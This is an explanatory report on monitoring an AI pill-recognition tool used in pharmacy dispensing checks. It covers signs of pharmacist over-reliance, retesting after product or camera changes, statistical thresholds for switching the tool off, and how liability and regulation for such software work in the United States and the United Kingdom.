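Rubber-stamping is approving a vial without really checking it. High agreement with the AI doesn't prove that pharmacists are rubber-stamping, because the AI is nearly always right, but agreement can still be too high. If the AI gives wrong advice on 1.54% of vials and pharmacists agree with it on 99.9%, they must be following at least about 94% of its wrong advice. In the weekly example, most of the wrong advice is false rejections, so the first visible sign might be a pile of good vials waiting to be refilled.

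Approval speed is another clue. Unaided pharmacists in the eye-tracking study typically looked at the two images for more than a second in total, so an approval half a second after the photograph appears can't include a proper comparison. One such approval may be a slip, but managers should pay attention if the share grows over several months. They should also worry if pharmacists approve look-alike pairs as quickly as capsules that are easy to identify, or stop choosing "unsure".

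Seeded false approvals provide the most direct evidence of over-reliance on the AI. If pharmacists catch 80% of them in the first month and 60% in the sixth, something has changed, regardless of how they answer the trust questionnaire. Quick overrides also need monitoring, because a pharmacist who overrides every "reject" within a second is not reconsidering her first answer.

None of these signs identifies the cause. Understaffing could produce all of them, and in that case more training would be the wrong response.

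### Checks after something changes

Pharmacies change suppliers often, so a tool that has passed its tests may soon encounter unfamiliar tablets. The software should give no advice on a new product code until staff have tested it on photographs of known examples taken with the pharmacy's own camera. If it answers correctly on all of 60 photographs, staff can conclude only that its error rate is probably below 5%. Concluding that the rate is probably below 1% takes about 300 photographs with no errors, so high-risk drugs need more photographs than others.

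Adding a product can also make the model less accurate on older ones, because the new tablet may resemble them. After any update, the developer should retest the model on a fixed set of photographs that includes every dangerous confusion found so far, and compare the results product by product. After a change of camera, lighting or vial brand, the model needs a new calibration check and a week or two of silent running. A redesigned screen doesn't change the model but may change what pharmacists do, so it should be tested in the simulation again. The pharmacy should keep the previous version ready to restore.

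### Rules for switching it off

If a seeded vial gets past the collection shelf, the trial should stop immediately until the coordinator has explained how it happened. If a false approval contributes to a patient receiving a high-risk drug, the software should immediately stop advising on that product and its look-alikes at every site that uses it. The pharmacist in charge should be able to switch the advice off without asking the vendor.

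Detecting slower changes requires a threshold agreed in advance. With 19 false flags expected in a week, chance alone would produce 32 or more about once in several years, so 32 is a fair threshold for starting an investigation. The investigation would first check for a dirty lens or a new manufacturer.

The evaluator could examine results for seeded false approvals in blocks of 40. If pharmacists normally miss 20%, they will miss about eight per block, and the chance of missing 15 or more is below 1%. A rule that stops the trial at 15 misses would rarely stop a good system. If the miss rate doubled to 40%, the rule would stop the trial at the first block about two times in three. Twenty pharmacies would complete a block in less than a week, but one would need about four months, which is a strong reason to pool results.

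Pharmacies can safely stop using the AI only if staff can still do dispensing checks without it. Regular sessions without AI keep staff in practice and show whether their own accuracy has slipped.

### Who answers for an error in the United States

A pharmacist who uses AI software is still responsible for approving a misfill. Lester and colleagues note that pharmacists can be held legally responsible when a medication error harms a patient. The pharmacy's owner or the software's developer may share the liability, depending on state law and the facts of the case.

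Each state's pharmacy board decides who may do the final check, so a chain that operates in several states needs an answer from each board. Wisconsin's provision for automated verification is in its rules for institutional pharmacies, so a community pharmacy there shouldn't assume that the AI can do the final check in the pharmacist's place.

Federal law determines whether the software itself counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets that exclusion in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised in January. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria, two of which could be a problem for pill recognition.

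One excludes software that analyses a medical image, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A photograph of tablets shows no part of a patient, so a developer could argue that it isn't a medical image. The statute's wording doesn't settle this, so a developer should ask the FDA before relying on that argument.

The other concerns overreliance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes it as requiring that the software enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. A display that names the expected imprint beside an enlarged photograph more plausibly meets this requirement than a green tick alone. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how time-critical the decision is and how far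 the software automates it. A five-second check could count against the developer, and automatically releasing high-confidence vials would make the developer's case much weaker.

If a product fails a criterion, the exclusion doesn't apply and the developer may have to satisfy the rules for devices, but the product isn't banned. Meeting all four criteria doesn't determine who pays when a patient is harmed.

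### Who answers for an error in the United Kingdom

UK law on dispensing errors applies whether or not the pharmacist had AI advice. The Pharmacy (Preparation and Dispensing Errors – Registered Pharmacies) Order 2018 gives pharmacists and pharmacy technicians a defence to certain criminal charges over an inadvertent error. One condition is that they take reasonable steps to tell the patient promptly once they know about the error. The order does not protect them from civil claims or professional discipline. In Great Britain, the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates the profession, also expects pharmacy owners to identify and manage the risks of their services, including those of an AI checking tool.

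The software can't be held legally responsible, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, has confirmed this. The article also describes a public call for evidence that received 761 responses. Between 77% and 88% of respondents, depending on the group, said the current liability framework was insufficient or had significant gaps.

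The call came from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up in 2025. The commission published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026. Bone (2026), in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*, highlighted the point that matters most to pharmacists, that health professionals need to know what they are responsible for when they use AI. Marshall (2026), in *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, noted that The Pharmaceutical Journal had made the same point more than 18 months earlier.

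The commission wants to divide responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, contracts should set out each side's risk controls so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A pharmacy's contract could specify who runs the checks after a change of product, who reviews the logs, who may switch off the advice and how quickly the developer must respond to a false approval.

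Other proposals resemble the tests described above. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) proposes that new models first work under close supervision, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates, and that monitoring continue for as long as the product is in use. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists recommendations for change plans agreed in advance, which the FDA already uses, and for providers to train their staff.

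These plans are not yet duties. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) points out that the response does not immediately change the law. It is also unclear how pill-recognition software would be classified. HTN reports the commission's concern that many AI products enter the lowest-risk class on the manufacturer's own declaration, and that some may need more oversight.

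The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected problems with medicines and devices, already covers AI-enabled medical devices, though many clinicians don't know this. If the pill-recognition software counts as a device, a pharmacy that finds a dangerous false approval can report it to the scheme as well as to the developer. The pharmacy should do so even when the pharmacist caught the error, because another pharmacy may be using the same model.
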